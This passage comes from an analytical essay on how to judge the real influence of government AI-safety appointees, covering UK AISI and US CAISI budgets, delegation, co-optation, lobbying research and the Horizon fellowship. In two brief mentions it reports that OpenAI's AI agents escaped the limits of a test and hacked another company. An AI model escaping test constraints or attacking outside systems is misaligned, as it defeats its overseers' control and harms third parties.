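Other people told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. The White House official who spoke to The Information similarly said that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. This official had an interest in making the change look good, but an evaluator whose results go straight to decision-makers may matter more than one who publishes reports they never read.

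Both readings can be true, in which case the staff would gain access but lose formal authority. The model of real authority could also explain the timing. When AI testing was a minor subject, senior officials had little to gain from studying it and could leave it to specialists. As the stakes rose, studying it became worthwhile, and specialists had to expect more people to overrule them.

The number of superiors matters too. Besides Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross, the appointee now has Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom Trump named AI czar in October to coordinate the government's work. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes another coordinating body. According to Aghion and Tirole, superiors who disagree may each veto what the others accept, which weakens the subordinate. But a skilful subordinate can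 sometimes get their own way by playing superiors off against each other.

Knowing what happened to particular test results after the move would help in choosing between the two readings. If CAISI found a serious danger in an American company's model and the White House pressed the company to delay the release, that would support the prominence reading, particularly if officials had previously favoured the release. A draft evaluation whose main finding was dropped between the centre and the White House would support the critics.

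### UK AISI's legal position

UK AISI has no power to block a release either. *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the institute "is not a regulator". Companies cooperate voluntarily, and the committee warned that this does not guarantee the institute access to a new model before release, news of an incident, or any action when its safety assessment differs from the company's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also note that the institute cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill.

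ControlAI, a campaign group that wants the institute to become an independent regulator, pointed out in a briefing that the government had already promised to turn it from an advisory body into a statutory one. In September 2026, after AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped the limits of a test and hacked another company, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

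Later that month, Narayan (2026) replied to a different committee that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which did not commit it to any particular one. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents. In the same announcement, Narayan told companies that if they could not adequately control the risks, "do not release the system". Narayan did not order them to stop, which suggests that the minister had no power to block a release.

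In late November, the committee's list of gaps in British law still included the lack of powers to demand access to models and to restrict or halt their use. Filling those gaps would not necessarily give the institute's appointees more authority to make decisions. The committee wants the government, which answers to Parliament, to decide what risk is acceptable, with research institutions informing those decisions. A director of the institute might then gain a legal right to inspect a model, while a minister held the right to stop its use.

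### Unused powers and power without a title

A researcher who coded decision rights from statutes alone would sometimes record power that nobody could use. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, gave an example from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

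However, an unused power may still be effective. If an official could block the release of a dangerous model, companies might fix their models beforehand, and the official would never have to act. Superiors may also hold back on purpose. Aghion and Tirole describe some who build a reputation for overruling subordinates only on important matters, because overruling them on minor ones would discourage initiative. To tell an effective power from an empty one, an observer has to ask whether its holder had the staff and information to use it, and whether anyone changed their plans because of it.

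The ladder can also miss people who have a great deal of power but no formal right to it. UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had no authority over AI policy when they wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. Their institute calls itself "a research organisation" on the page that carries the letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day Burnham quoted the letter to MPs, including its warning that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. He called for "a new conversation about AI" and promised to publish the letter that afternoon, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

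This is good evidence of access, because few officials can expect a prime minister to read their words aloud within a day or so. It is weaker evidence of influence, because Liam Byrne, the MP who posted the transcript, had just asked Burnham about companies using AI to improve AI. Byrne also chairs the committee behind the November report, and wrote that it already contained many of the principles Burnham set out. The evidence of influence would be weaker still if Burnham's office had asked for the letter to support a course already chosen.

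Ministers also rely on the institute for facts. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), which informed Parliament about the risks in September, included among its evidence the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. A minister who cannot run such tests must take the result largely on trust. The British and American institutes have the same level of authority over release decisions, but in the autumn of 2026 British ministers were publicly citing their institute's work while the American one had stopped publishing.

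Aghion and Tirole suggest that one way to detect real authority is to see whom people court. Senator Budd's letter about CAISI is a small example. He addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios, who worked in the White House, and only sent a copy to Lutnick, whose department contained the centre. Budd evidently thought that Cairncross and Kratsios could let CAISI publish again, months before the first reports that its officials would move.

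Another method is to count how often a superior overrules a subordinate. Aghion and Tirole warn that the count needs correcting, because subordinates drop proposals they expect to be overruled. An appointee who proposes only what the minister already wants would never be overruled, much like Dahl's chameleon senator, who always voted with the majority. The appointee's abandoned drafts would be more informative, if the department kept them.

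## Control of money and staff

An appointee who has the authority to choose which AI models to test still needs money and people to run the tests. A unit can have a large budget while its head has almost no control over the money, so budgets and staff numbers are unreliable markers of influence, even though they appear in public documents more often than delegation letters do.

### What a budget figure leaves out

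In an invented case, a minister appoints someone to lead a testing unit with a budget of £60 million. Salaries and computing contracts that predate the appointee take up £58 million. The appointee may sign contracts of up to £100,000, but only the finance director can move money from biological tests to cyber tests. The department writes the bid for next year's budget without consulting the appointee.

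The unit's budget is large, but its head has only a limited right to spend it, may not move money between purposes and has little ability to win more. The head of a £5 million unit could start more new work than this if none of the money were already committed and they could choose projects freely. An appointee who can pay only for tests the minister has listed is probably supplying expertise. One who can redirect money is more likely to have influence, because a different person might have spent it on something else.

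Headcount is an equally incomplete measure of control. It does not show whether the appointee can choose staff and offer them jobs, or has enough freedom over pay for the best candidates to accept. Someone who inherits 100 employees and cannot recruit has less control than you would expect from the headcount.

### Who may spend in Britain

Parliament approves each British department's spending every year, but the department needs the Treasury's consent to commit money above certain limits. HM Treasury's *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026) explains that the Treasury usually sets these limits in a delegation letter, with separate limits for different types of spending. Novel or contentious spending generally needs consent whatever the amount, and testing unreleased AI models could be both. The guidance that accompanies the letter, *Novel Contentious or Repercussive* (2026),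 also requires officials to have sufficient legal powers and to make sure that the spending is feasible and good value.

In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), authority passes from the permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, to directors general, then to directors and deputy directors (DSIT, 2026). The permanent secretary still keeps primary accountability for public money, according to DSIT. DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) shows one committee for investments of £5 million to £40 million and another for anything larger.

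If a proposal fails the Treasury's standards, a minister can still order the spending in writing. An order to fund an appointee's project would be good evidence that the minister wanted it despite official objections. DSIT's ministers issued none in 2025–26.

Andy Burnham's government disbanded DSIT in the summer of 2026, although the AI Security Institute's website still describes the institute as part of the department. A minister told the House of Lords that the institute would join the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. This would put different officials between the institute and the Treasury, whether or not the budget changes.

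The Chief Secretary to the Treasury, a minister, must approve most pay packages worth more than £174,000 and bonuses above £25,000, under HM Treasury's *Senior civil service pay and reward* (2013, updated November 2025). Pay can exceed these thresholds, but scrutiny increases the further a salary exceeds them, according to HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025). Departments can now increase packages for new appointees by up to 5% without the Chief Secretary's approval, as Civil Service World's *Departments get greater freedom to raise senior salaries without ministerial approval* reported. For existing staff, departments need approval from Treasury ministers to raise pay costs by more than 3.5% in 2026/27, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil service pay remit guidance 2026 to 2027*.

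UK AISI tells applicants that it has "a unique structure within the government" that lets it operate like a start-up. This may be true of its working methods, but it does not show that its directors can set salaries. The Civil Service Commission allowed it to hire without open competition and limited the number of people it could hire this way.

### Who may spend in the United States

Congress appropriates money to American agencies, usually one year at a time. The White House budget office then apportions the money, releasing it by period or by project. The agency head allots shares to the bureaus, which pass money down to their units. Officials who commit more than Congress has provided violate the Antideficiency Act.

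An agency can often move money between purposes within the same account, but must usually notify Congress's appropriations committees if the sum is large. Moving it to a different account requires specific legal authority. CAISI's money therefore passes through the Commerce Department and NIST. With the same total budget, CAISI's director could have wide freedom to spend it or need a NIST signature for every contract.

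The public records that help with each question are different in the two countries:

| What to find out | British records | American records |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the budget | Departmental spending plans and annual Estimates | Appropriations acts and the committee statements that accompany them |
| Right to spend | Accounting officer system statements and delegation letters | Agency delegation orders |
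| Right to move money | Treasury guidance and delegation letters | Reprogramming and transfer rules in appropriations acts |
| Ability to win more | Bids, compared with the final settlement | Budget requests, compared with what Congress provided |
| Headcount | Departmental annual reports | Agency budget requests and federal workforce data |
| Hiring authority | Civil Service Commission approvals | Job notices that cite a special hiring authority |
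| Freedom over pay | Treasury and Cabinet Office pay guidance | Federal pay scales and exceptions to them |

The budget's size is usually the easiest entry to fill in, but the right to move money is one of the hardest because agencies and departments rarely publish the internal documents that show who has it.

Coders can't assume that a minister hand-picked everyone on a published list of exceptions to the normal hiring rules. The Civil Service Commission's *December 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) gives the name, department, job title and length of appointment of each senior person hired under an exception. It includes Lucy Chappell, the health department's chief scientific adviser, whose secondment the Commission extended by 12 months. She had won the post in an open competition, but the Commission counts every secondment as an exception.

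### Ian Hogarth and the taskforce's £100 million

The British government announced £100 million of initial funding for the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. The money was for the taskforce as a whole and was not an annual budget. The government named Ian Hogarth as chair about two months later, so he cannot have secured the funding in that role. He could have helped to secure it from outside government, but the evidence for that would have to date from before April.

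It is more plausible that Hogarth influenced how the taskforce used the money. In April, the government's stated aims included building British capability in foundation models and using them in public services. By the time the government announced his appointment, it was emphasising safety research, which suited his published views.

But the government announced the safety work and the chair together. Rishi Sunak may have settled on the aim first and then looked for someone who shared it, which would be the selection problem again. Hogarth's direct line to the Prime Minister is good evidence of access. To show influence over the budget, a researcher would need the spending plan officials drafted before June, the plan that replaced it, and a record of who asked for the changes.

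### UK AISI's budget since 2025

The Spending Review of June 2025, which set budgets across the British government, gave UK AISI £240 million out of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October, DSIT (2025) divided the same £240 million into £60 million a year for four years from April 2026.

DSIT had planned £66 million for the institute in 2025/26, so £60 million was a cut of about 9% before inflation. The department said the new sum was meant to "maintain current operations". Over the same period, it planned to raise funding for UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, by about 13% and to more than double the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

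The cut to the institute's budget does not by itself show that its leaders lost influence. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers. Its leaders might even have kept the cut from being larger. If the Treasury had first offered £40 million, and other directors would have accepted it, keeping the budget at £60 million would count as influence.

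DSIT called its figures a guide and kept the right to move money between years, reallocate underspends and cut programmes that performed poorly. In 2025–26 the department's AI group underspent its capital budget by £21.3 million because of a supercomputer project. That is about a third of the £66 million planned for the institute that year, but the institute's directors would have needed senior approval to use it. The report's table of main spending areas has no separate line for the institute, so it doesn't show how much of its budget the institute spent.

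On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the money is for testing new AI systems, doing research and developing technical standards. The announcement does not specify a period for this funding, although it lists £10 million a year for research on AI and jobs. If the Treasury spread the £120 million evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

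The package also includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £70 million for a centre that will look for cyber vulnerabilities. Neither sum belongs to the institute. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits are valuable but leave the lab little freedom, because it cannot pay salaries with them.

### Comparing the two institutes

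| Body | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| British taskforce | £100 million | Initial funding, announced April 2023 | The taskforce as a whole |
| UK AISI | £66 million | 2025/26 | Planned research and development budget |
| UK AISI | £60 million a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Current operations |
| UK AISI | £120 million extra | Announced October 2026 | Testing, research and technical standards |
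| CAISI | $10 million a year | Reported November 2026 | The centre's annual allocation |

The Associated Press story carried by ABC News put CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the extra £120 million into $161 million. At that exchange rate, the £60 million planned for 2026/27 is about $80 million, so the one-eighth figure matches that plan and seems to leave out the new money. If the British budget rose to £100 million a year, CAISI would have about one-thirteenth as much.

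UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, a figure that excludes policy and administrative staff. Payroll counts can also miss contractors. DSIT's core department had 253 contractors paid at least £245 a day in March 2026. The Associated Press called the American centre "tiny" and reported departures. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

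The budget gap makes it likely that UK AISI can run more tests than CAISI. It is much weaker evidence about the people in charge, because it could reflect the two governments' priorities. CAISI's budget also did not protect its director's job. In April 2026 the US government hired a director and dismissed them within days.

### Why the extra £120 million is weak evidence of influence

The October money may have been a response to events and warnings from outside UK AISI, though UK AISI's supporters could cite it as proof that its leaders had persuaded ministers. OpenAI's agents escaped their test in July, and the House of Commons letter to Narayan about them followed on 4 September. On 12 October, Narayan said in a speech that companies and their employees had made "extraordinary predictions" about AI in recent weeks, and that the government took such warnings extremely seriously. The Treasury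 announced the money 12 days later.

Hürriyet Daily News also linked the announcement to pressure on governments after security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Ministers may therefore have changed their minds because of events that would have happened under any director. The package included new money for cyber defence and biosecurity too, which suggests a general change in priorities rather than one successful bid from the institute.

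An incident can, however, convince a Chancellor to spend more on AI security without settling how much to spend or which body should receive the money. If any competent director would have won £90 million after the July incident, and the actual directors' bid won £120 million, their influence would account for £30 million of the increase. The incident and the institute's existing reputation would account for the rest. The £90 million and £30 million figures are invented, but a claim about the real £120 million needs a similar comparison.

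The same caution would apply if CAISI's budget grew. By August 2026, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so an increase might be due more to OpenAI's lobbying than to anyone who worked at the centre.

### Evidence that would connect a budget to an appointee

The best evidence would be a dated bid written by the appointee, along with the department's earlier draft and the Treasury's first offer. If the bid predated the incident and the final settlement adopted its unusual features, such as a new kind of test that nobody else had proposed, the match would be less likely to be a coincidence. A bid written after the incident at a minister's request would fit expertise supply better, particularly if the minister had already fixed the amount.

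A programme that the appointee created would also help show influence. UK AISI leads a £5 million Challenge Fund that awards up to £200,000 to each research project on AI security, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Leading the fund gives the institute some say over which researchers receive public money, but someone other than the appointee may have devised it. To credit an appointee, a researcher would want the original proposal, its author's name and evidence that the department had not already planned something similar.

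Smaller spending decisions can reveal more than the total budget. If an appointee moved £2 million from one line of research to another, and the previous head had refused to, that would be better evidence of influence than a £40 million increase that ministers gave to every security body. Researchers can request records of these decisions under freedom of information laws, though departments may withhold advice to ministers and details that affect national security.

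## Signs of a seat without power and of a hire for skill

An appointee with no authority over decisions or control of money may still see the minister every week, or run tests that nobody else in the department could run. They may also do neither, as when a minister appoints a well-known researcher, never calls them, and gives the technical work to a contractor. An observer who has ruled out influence therefore needs separate evidence to classify the post as access or expertise supply.

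### Markers of access

Published meeting records are better evidence of outsiders' access to ministers than of appointees' access. British departments regularly publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but the lists leave out meetings with the department's own staff. A campaigner who met a minister four times last year may therefore disappear from the lists after taking a government post, even though their access has probably increased. To study an appointee's access, a researcher needs the minister's diary or private messages, which seldom become public unless an inquiry demands them.

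An appointee who reports directly to a minister is more likely to have access, because fewer officials can filter what the appointee sends. Jade Leung's former title, Prime Minister's Adviser on AI, suggests that she reported directly to the Prime Minister, but it does not show how often they spoke. Another sign of access is whether an appointee's papers reach the minister as written or a private secretary summarises them first.

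Attendance at decisive meetings is stronger evidence of influence, though these meetings can be hard to identify. If a minister and two aides settle a plan on Friday and a committee approves it on Monday, a seat on the committee shows little influence. A researcher should find out who saw the draft while several options were still open, and who stayed in the room after presenting their own item.

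Some advisers are legally entitled to a response. Under the US Federal Advisory Committee Act, when a presidential advisory committee makes public recommendations, the president or a delegate has a year to tell Congress what the government will do about them, or why it will do nothing. Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 similarly requires the government to respond to the Climate Change Committee's annual progress reports. Even a hostile minister must therefore address the advice, but the government can meet this duty while rejecting every recommendation.

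### Co-optation

*TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), by the sociologist Philip Selznick, is the classic account of how an institution can offer outsiders a seat and keep the power. Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, an agency Congress created in 1933 to build dams, supply electricity and improve farmland in a poor part of the American South. He defined co-optation, which can include absorbing critics, as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to ward off threats to its stability or existence.

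In formal co-optation, an organisation that needs legitimacy gives outsiders visible positions. The outsiders share responsibility for the policy and often some of the administrative work, while the organisation keeps the power to decide. At the Tennessee Valley Authority, farmers' associations helped run a programme that tested the agency's fertilisers, but the agricultural colleges' local agents kept most of the control.

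In informal co-optation, an organisation gives real power to a group strong enough to threaten it, usually without admitting that it has done so. The TVA left its farm programme to the colleges, which had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby for better-off farmers. These partners led the TVA to oppose other federal farm programmes and to keep less of the land around its reservoirs in public ownership. A count of seats at the TVA would have included the farmers' associations but not the Farm Bureau.

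Suppose a hundred scientists publish a letter attacking a government's AI policy, and the minister appoints one of them to chair an advisory panel. The panel has no staff, cannot publish without permission, and first meets after the minister has announced a new plan. The chair spends most of the year explaining the plan to former colleagues. This looks like formal co-optation, because the chair shares the blame for a plan they had no chance to shape.

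The timing alone would not establish co-optation, since a minister persuaded by the letter might also appoint one of its signatories. Drafts of the plan from before and after the letter would help to distinguish co-optation from persuasion. The chair also has some leverage, because a public resignation would take back the legitimacy the appointment gave. If the chair wins a change in the plan by threatening to leave, and the likely replacement would have kept quiet, the appointment has given the chair influence even though it was an attempt at co-optation.

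### Markers of expertise supply

A department that hires for skill usually knows what it wants done. A job description such as "build tests of whether a model can help to make a pathogen" fits expertise supply better than "advise the minister on AI strategy". But someone hired to build tests may be drafting strategy six months later, so the description should be checked against the work the person actually does.

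Special hiring routes and special pay also suggest a hire for skill. When a British department hires a specialist without open competition, its officials presumably think they lack a skill, though a minister who just wants a particular person might use the same route. A fixed term suggests a specific task with an end, especially if the term ends with the project. A job that ends when the minister leaves, as a special adviser's does, is tied more closely to the minister than to the task.

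A small pool of qualified people is also evidence of expertise supply, because a department that needs one of them cannot be selective about their opinions. Few people had Paul Christiano's qualifications when Raimondo appointed him. But if most of the pool belongs to the AI risk network, the appointment may still reflect the network's influence rather than the appointee's. People with scarce skills can also set conditions. A researcher who agrees to join only if the institute tests for models escaping human control may have changed the institute's goals before starting work.

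The most informative question is whether an equally skilled person with other views would produce the same work. Counting how many of 500 hacking tasks a model completes hardly depends on the tester's opinions, but choosing the tasks might, and so might deciding whether a 30% success rate is alarming. A department could give the raw results to two specialists who disagree about AI risk and ask each to write the conclusions separately. If their conclusions match, interpreting those results is expertise supply. If they differ on whether the model is dangerous, the choice of specialist matters, and whoever fills the post has some room for influence.

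### Whom lobbyists know and what they know

Economists have tried to work out whether clients pay American lobbyists, many of whom used to work in government, for their contacts or their knowledge. Critics of lobbyists think clients are paying for access to politicians, while lobbyists tend to credit their own understanding of policy. Earnings alone are not enough to determine who is right, because a former Senate aide usually has both contacts and knowledge.

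*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates access from expertise by studying former Senate aides who became lobbyists. When the senator they worked for leaves office, they lose a contact in the Senate but know as much about legislation as before. Their revenue fell by 24% on average after such departures. Conversable Economist's *Why Lobbyists Get Paid* (2012) quotes the study's estimate of that loss, about $182,000 a year for the typical former aide, and adds that these lobbyists became less likely to stay in the industry.

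*The Power of K Street*, an article by the same economists about an earlier version of the study, explains that aides' revenue dropped sharply at the senator's exit rather than drifting down beforehand. It should have drifted down beforehand as well if the drop arose because weaker aides had worked for senators whose careers were already declining. The earlier version also found that the loss lasted at least three years, that senators were worth more to their former aides than House members were to theirs, and that senior politicians were worth more than junior ones.

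In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) studied records of about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaign. They counted a lobbyist as a specialist if, in every active year, at least a quarter of the lobbyist's work by value was on the same issue.

They then looked at members of Congress who changed committees. A lobbyist who sells knowledge of health care should stay with health care when a friendly senator moves to defence, while one who sells contacts should follow the senator. Lobbyists with an earlier connection to a politician took up the politician's new subjects 17% to 77% more than the average pair of lobbyist and politician, depending on the statistical controls. Specialists followed politicians less than other lobbyists did, and the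 study found no evidence that lobbyists followed politicians from the opposite party.

The test for knowledge draws on theories of persuasion, in which a politician who wants to know the truth gains from hearing people with opposing biases, because each makes it harder for the other to exaggerate. A politician who only trades favours has no such reason to look outside the party. About 17% of the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a politician came from the other party, and the share was about 9 percentage points higher among specialists. Politicians therefore seem to want information from some lobbyists, though opposite-party specialists made up only 7.6% of the average politician's connections.

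Clients paid for both expertise and contacts, but more for contacts. A lobbying contract cost 3% to 5% more if the team included a specialist in a relevant issue, and 8% to 10% more if a member was connected to a politician who worked on that issue. Lobbyists linked to a party also earned more when that party was in power. But specialists did not earn more when Congress became busier with their issue, because non-specialists took on the extra work.

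### Using these tests on appointees

Donations and fees are of little use for studying a government post, but the reasoning behind the tests carries over:

| What happened to lobbyists | What to look for with an appointee |
|---|---|
| Revenue fell when a former employer left the Senate | The post continues after the minister leaves, but the invitations to meetings stop |
| Lobbyists changed subject when a connected politician changed committee | The adviser moves with the minister from technology to health |
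| Politicians' specialist contacts came from the other party more often than their non-specialist contacts did | A minister appoints or keeps someone who publicly disagrees with them |

The first two would suggest that the appointee relied on access to one person. Appointing a known opponent fits expertise supply, but it could also be formal co-optation, so the appointee's actual duties help to tell them apart.

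Connections and expertise partly overlap, even for lobbyists. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that a connected lobbyist may be valuable because they know a politician's constituency well or have earned the politician's trust. That knowledge loses its value when the politician leaves, so part of the 24% may reflect the loss of very narrow expertise. An adviser's understanding of how one minister thinks also loses its value when that minister leaves.

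The finding that contacts command a higher price than expertise carries over less well. Fees reflect what clients expect to gain, and a client can pay a great deal for a meeting that changes nothing. The measure of expertise is also broad. Large lobbying firms employed few people with technical training, even for biotechnology or nuclear energy, so most specialists in the data were not scientists. Other lobbyists could take up a busy issue quickly, which kept specialists' fees down. But hardly anyone can learn to test AI models for biological dangers in a few weeks, so a government short of testers may have to pay much more for knowledge than for contacts.

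The value of each asset may also depend on timing. *From the Halls of Congress to K Street*, a later study, found that former congressional staff earned more than other lobbyists in times of uncertainty. Government experience brings both contacts and knowledge of procedure, so the finding does not favour either explanation. It is still a reason to expect an appointee's access to vary over time, and to record the date of each meeting.

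### How the Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon fellowship places people with knowledge of AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in Congress, federal agencies and Washington think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the fellowship and used money from Open Philanthropy to do so in 2023. According to the notice for the 2026 cohort on Opportunity Desk, a listings site, the fellowship is meant to help a government that "often struggles to find and retain" technical expertise.

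Successful applicants first take a part-time remote policy course. For the 2027 cohort, the course ends with a weekend in Washington, where fellows meet dozens of technology policy experts. In April and May, they look for a host office. Fellows choose which offices to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions, applications and interview practice, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026). Most receive several offers, and nearly all find a placement. Work usually begins in the summer.

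Horizon pays the fellow's salary and benefits. A recent notice from Rutgers University gives the range as $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, for one to two years. The host organisation fully supervises and directs the fellow's work, according to PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. On these terms, a senator can give a fellow orders, but Horizon gives none about policy even though it pays the fellow.

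These arrangements fit expertise supply in that the term is fixed, the host sets the tasks, and the programme recruits people for technical knowledge. But the host does not pay the fellow's salary, so its willingness to take one is weaker evidence of a real shortage than a department's decision to spend its own money on a specialist. Besides technical skill, the training gives fellows contacts through introductions and a weekend of networking, and contacts are much of what the lobbyists' clients were paying for.

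### The dispute over the fellows

In Politico's October 2023 report on Open Philanthropy's funding, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Brendan Bordelon counted more than a dozen AI fellows, some of them at think tanks. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Bordelon wrote that the fellows were already taking part in negotiations over AI legislation and had close ties to a network that wanted Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks.

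Bordelon reported that Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the work on AI legislation under the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, quotes these details. It also reports AI researcher Deborah Raji's objection that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so licences would entrench the leading firms.

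This is good evidence that fellows had access to important offices. Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune's AI newsletter, went further and described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence" through fellows who were directly influencing policy. "Covertly" is hard to accept, because Politico had found the Blumenthal fellow's background in a biography on Horizon's website. To show influence, we would need evidence that the fellows changed something. If Blumenthal's staff had a licensing plan before the fellow arrived, the fellow may only have helped to write it.

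Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told reporters that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to help write laws about itself, and called this a conflict of interest. His criticism does not depend on influence, because a conflict of interest exists as soon as someone is paid by a party with a stake in their work, whether or not the work changes. His description fits a fellow from OpenAI better than it fits the funder, which was a foundation, not an AI company, though Politico reported that it had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

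Horizon answered that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the two organisations were separate and rejected concerns that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. He said Horizon's founders first ran the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up a legal entity that could pay salaries itself.

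These replies would matter if critics had alleged that the funder instructed the fellows. They don't settle whether the fellows lean one way as a group, because a programme can attract like-minded people without asking about their opinions. An effective altruism website listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "global catastrophic risks", but Binghamton and Rutgers also advertised it to their students, so the applicants come from more than one community. The balance among the fellows would be better evidence than either side's account of the recruiting.

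Heinrich is a Democrat, and Rounds and Young are Republicans. Offices from both parties took fellows from the same programme, as one would expect if they wanted technical help. This only partly resembles the test on lobbyists, because concern about AI risk did not follow party lines and a Republican senator had no particular reason to see a Horizon fellow as an opponent.

### Who would have done the work instead

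Most appointees should be compared with the runner-up, but a Horizon fellow may not have had one. If the office had no money for an AI specialist, it would probably have had nobody in the role, or a general staffer with six other subjects to cover. The fellow's influence could then be larger than in a post the office would have filled anyway, because even ordinary technical advice might change a bill that nobody else had time to read closely. The size of that influence would depend on what the senator would have decided without the advice.

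The fellow's influence would differ from the funder's. If another Horizon fellow from the same cohort would have given similar advice, the individual fellow had little influence. The programme could still have had a good deal of influence, because it created the position. A useful study would compare the bills drafted by offices that received a fellow with those drafted by offices that wanted one but didn't get one.

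### The fellowship in 2025 and 2026

The programme kept recruiting after Donald Trump returned to office. Applications for the 2026 cohort closed in August 2025, and a call for the 2027 cohort was circulating in July 2026. The Rutgers notice lists the White House, the Department of Commerce and the Department of War among the places that have taken fellows. The name "Department of War" dates from September 2025, but Horizon may have used it for earlier placements at the Department of Defense. It is therefore unclear from the list how many fellows worked in the Trump administration.

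Horizon's founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* that the programme has to choose people who will accept public-sector salaries in the long run, because it wants them to stay in public service. Most fellows had a base salary of $105,000 at the time. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the organisation to donors, reports that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. The notice on PCDN makes a slightly looser claim that also counts graduate study.

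If a Senate committee or an agency uses its own budget to keep a fellow on the same technical task after outside funding for the salary ends, it probably values the fellow's skill. This would be a fairly good test of expertise supply, but the published success rates can't be used for it because they combine former fellows whose hosts hired them with those who went to think tanks, other offices or university.

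## Who stays when the government changes

A change of government tests other appointees much as the end of outside funding tests a fellow. A new minister with different aims replaces the one who chose them, and the appointees either keep a role or lose it.

### Person, post, mission and policy

A person, a post, a mission and a policy can each survive a change of government, and people often take the survival of one as proof of another. The person survives if the government still employs them to work on the same subject. The post survives if the position still exists with much the same duties, whoever holds it. The mission survives if the organisation keeps working on the same problem. The policy survives if a rule or programme that the appointee wanted stays in force.

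The job of AI adviser to the British Prime Minister has outlasted three holders. Henry de Zoete held it under Rishi Sunak, followed by the technology investor Matt Clifford and then Jade Leung under Keir Starmer. Andy Burnham kept the position when he reorganised the government in July 2026, according to the official fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*.

But the duties have changed. De Zoete led the AI strategy that included the first safety summit. According to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), Leung was to help Britain gain the benefits of "transformative AI" and prepare for its effects, as part of a plan for economic growth. EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, adds preparing for AI's effect on jobs to the duties. A researcher could therefore count one post by title or three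 by duties.

Missions can also outlive policies. Schwartz recounts in *Trump's AI Agenda Collides With Reality* that President Trump revoked many of the Biden administration's AI measures three days into his second term. The American institute survived under a new name. NIST (2025) announced that the renamed centre would continue to operate inside the agency and help companies test their models.

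The British government dropped "safety" from its AI institute's name in February 2025. Ten days later it told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). Risk from the models was a main concern of the AI risk network, so the name change is poor evidence that the government had abandoned the old mission.

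### What staying and leaving can show

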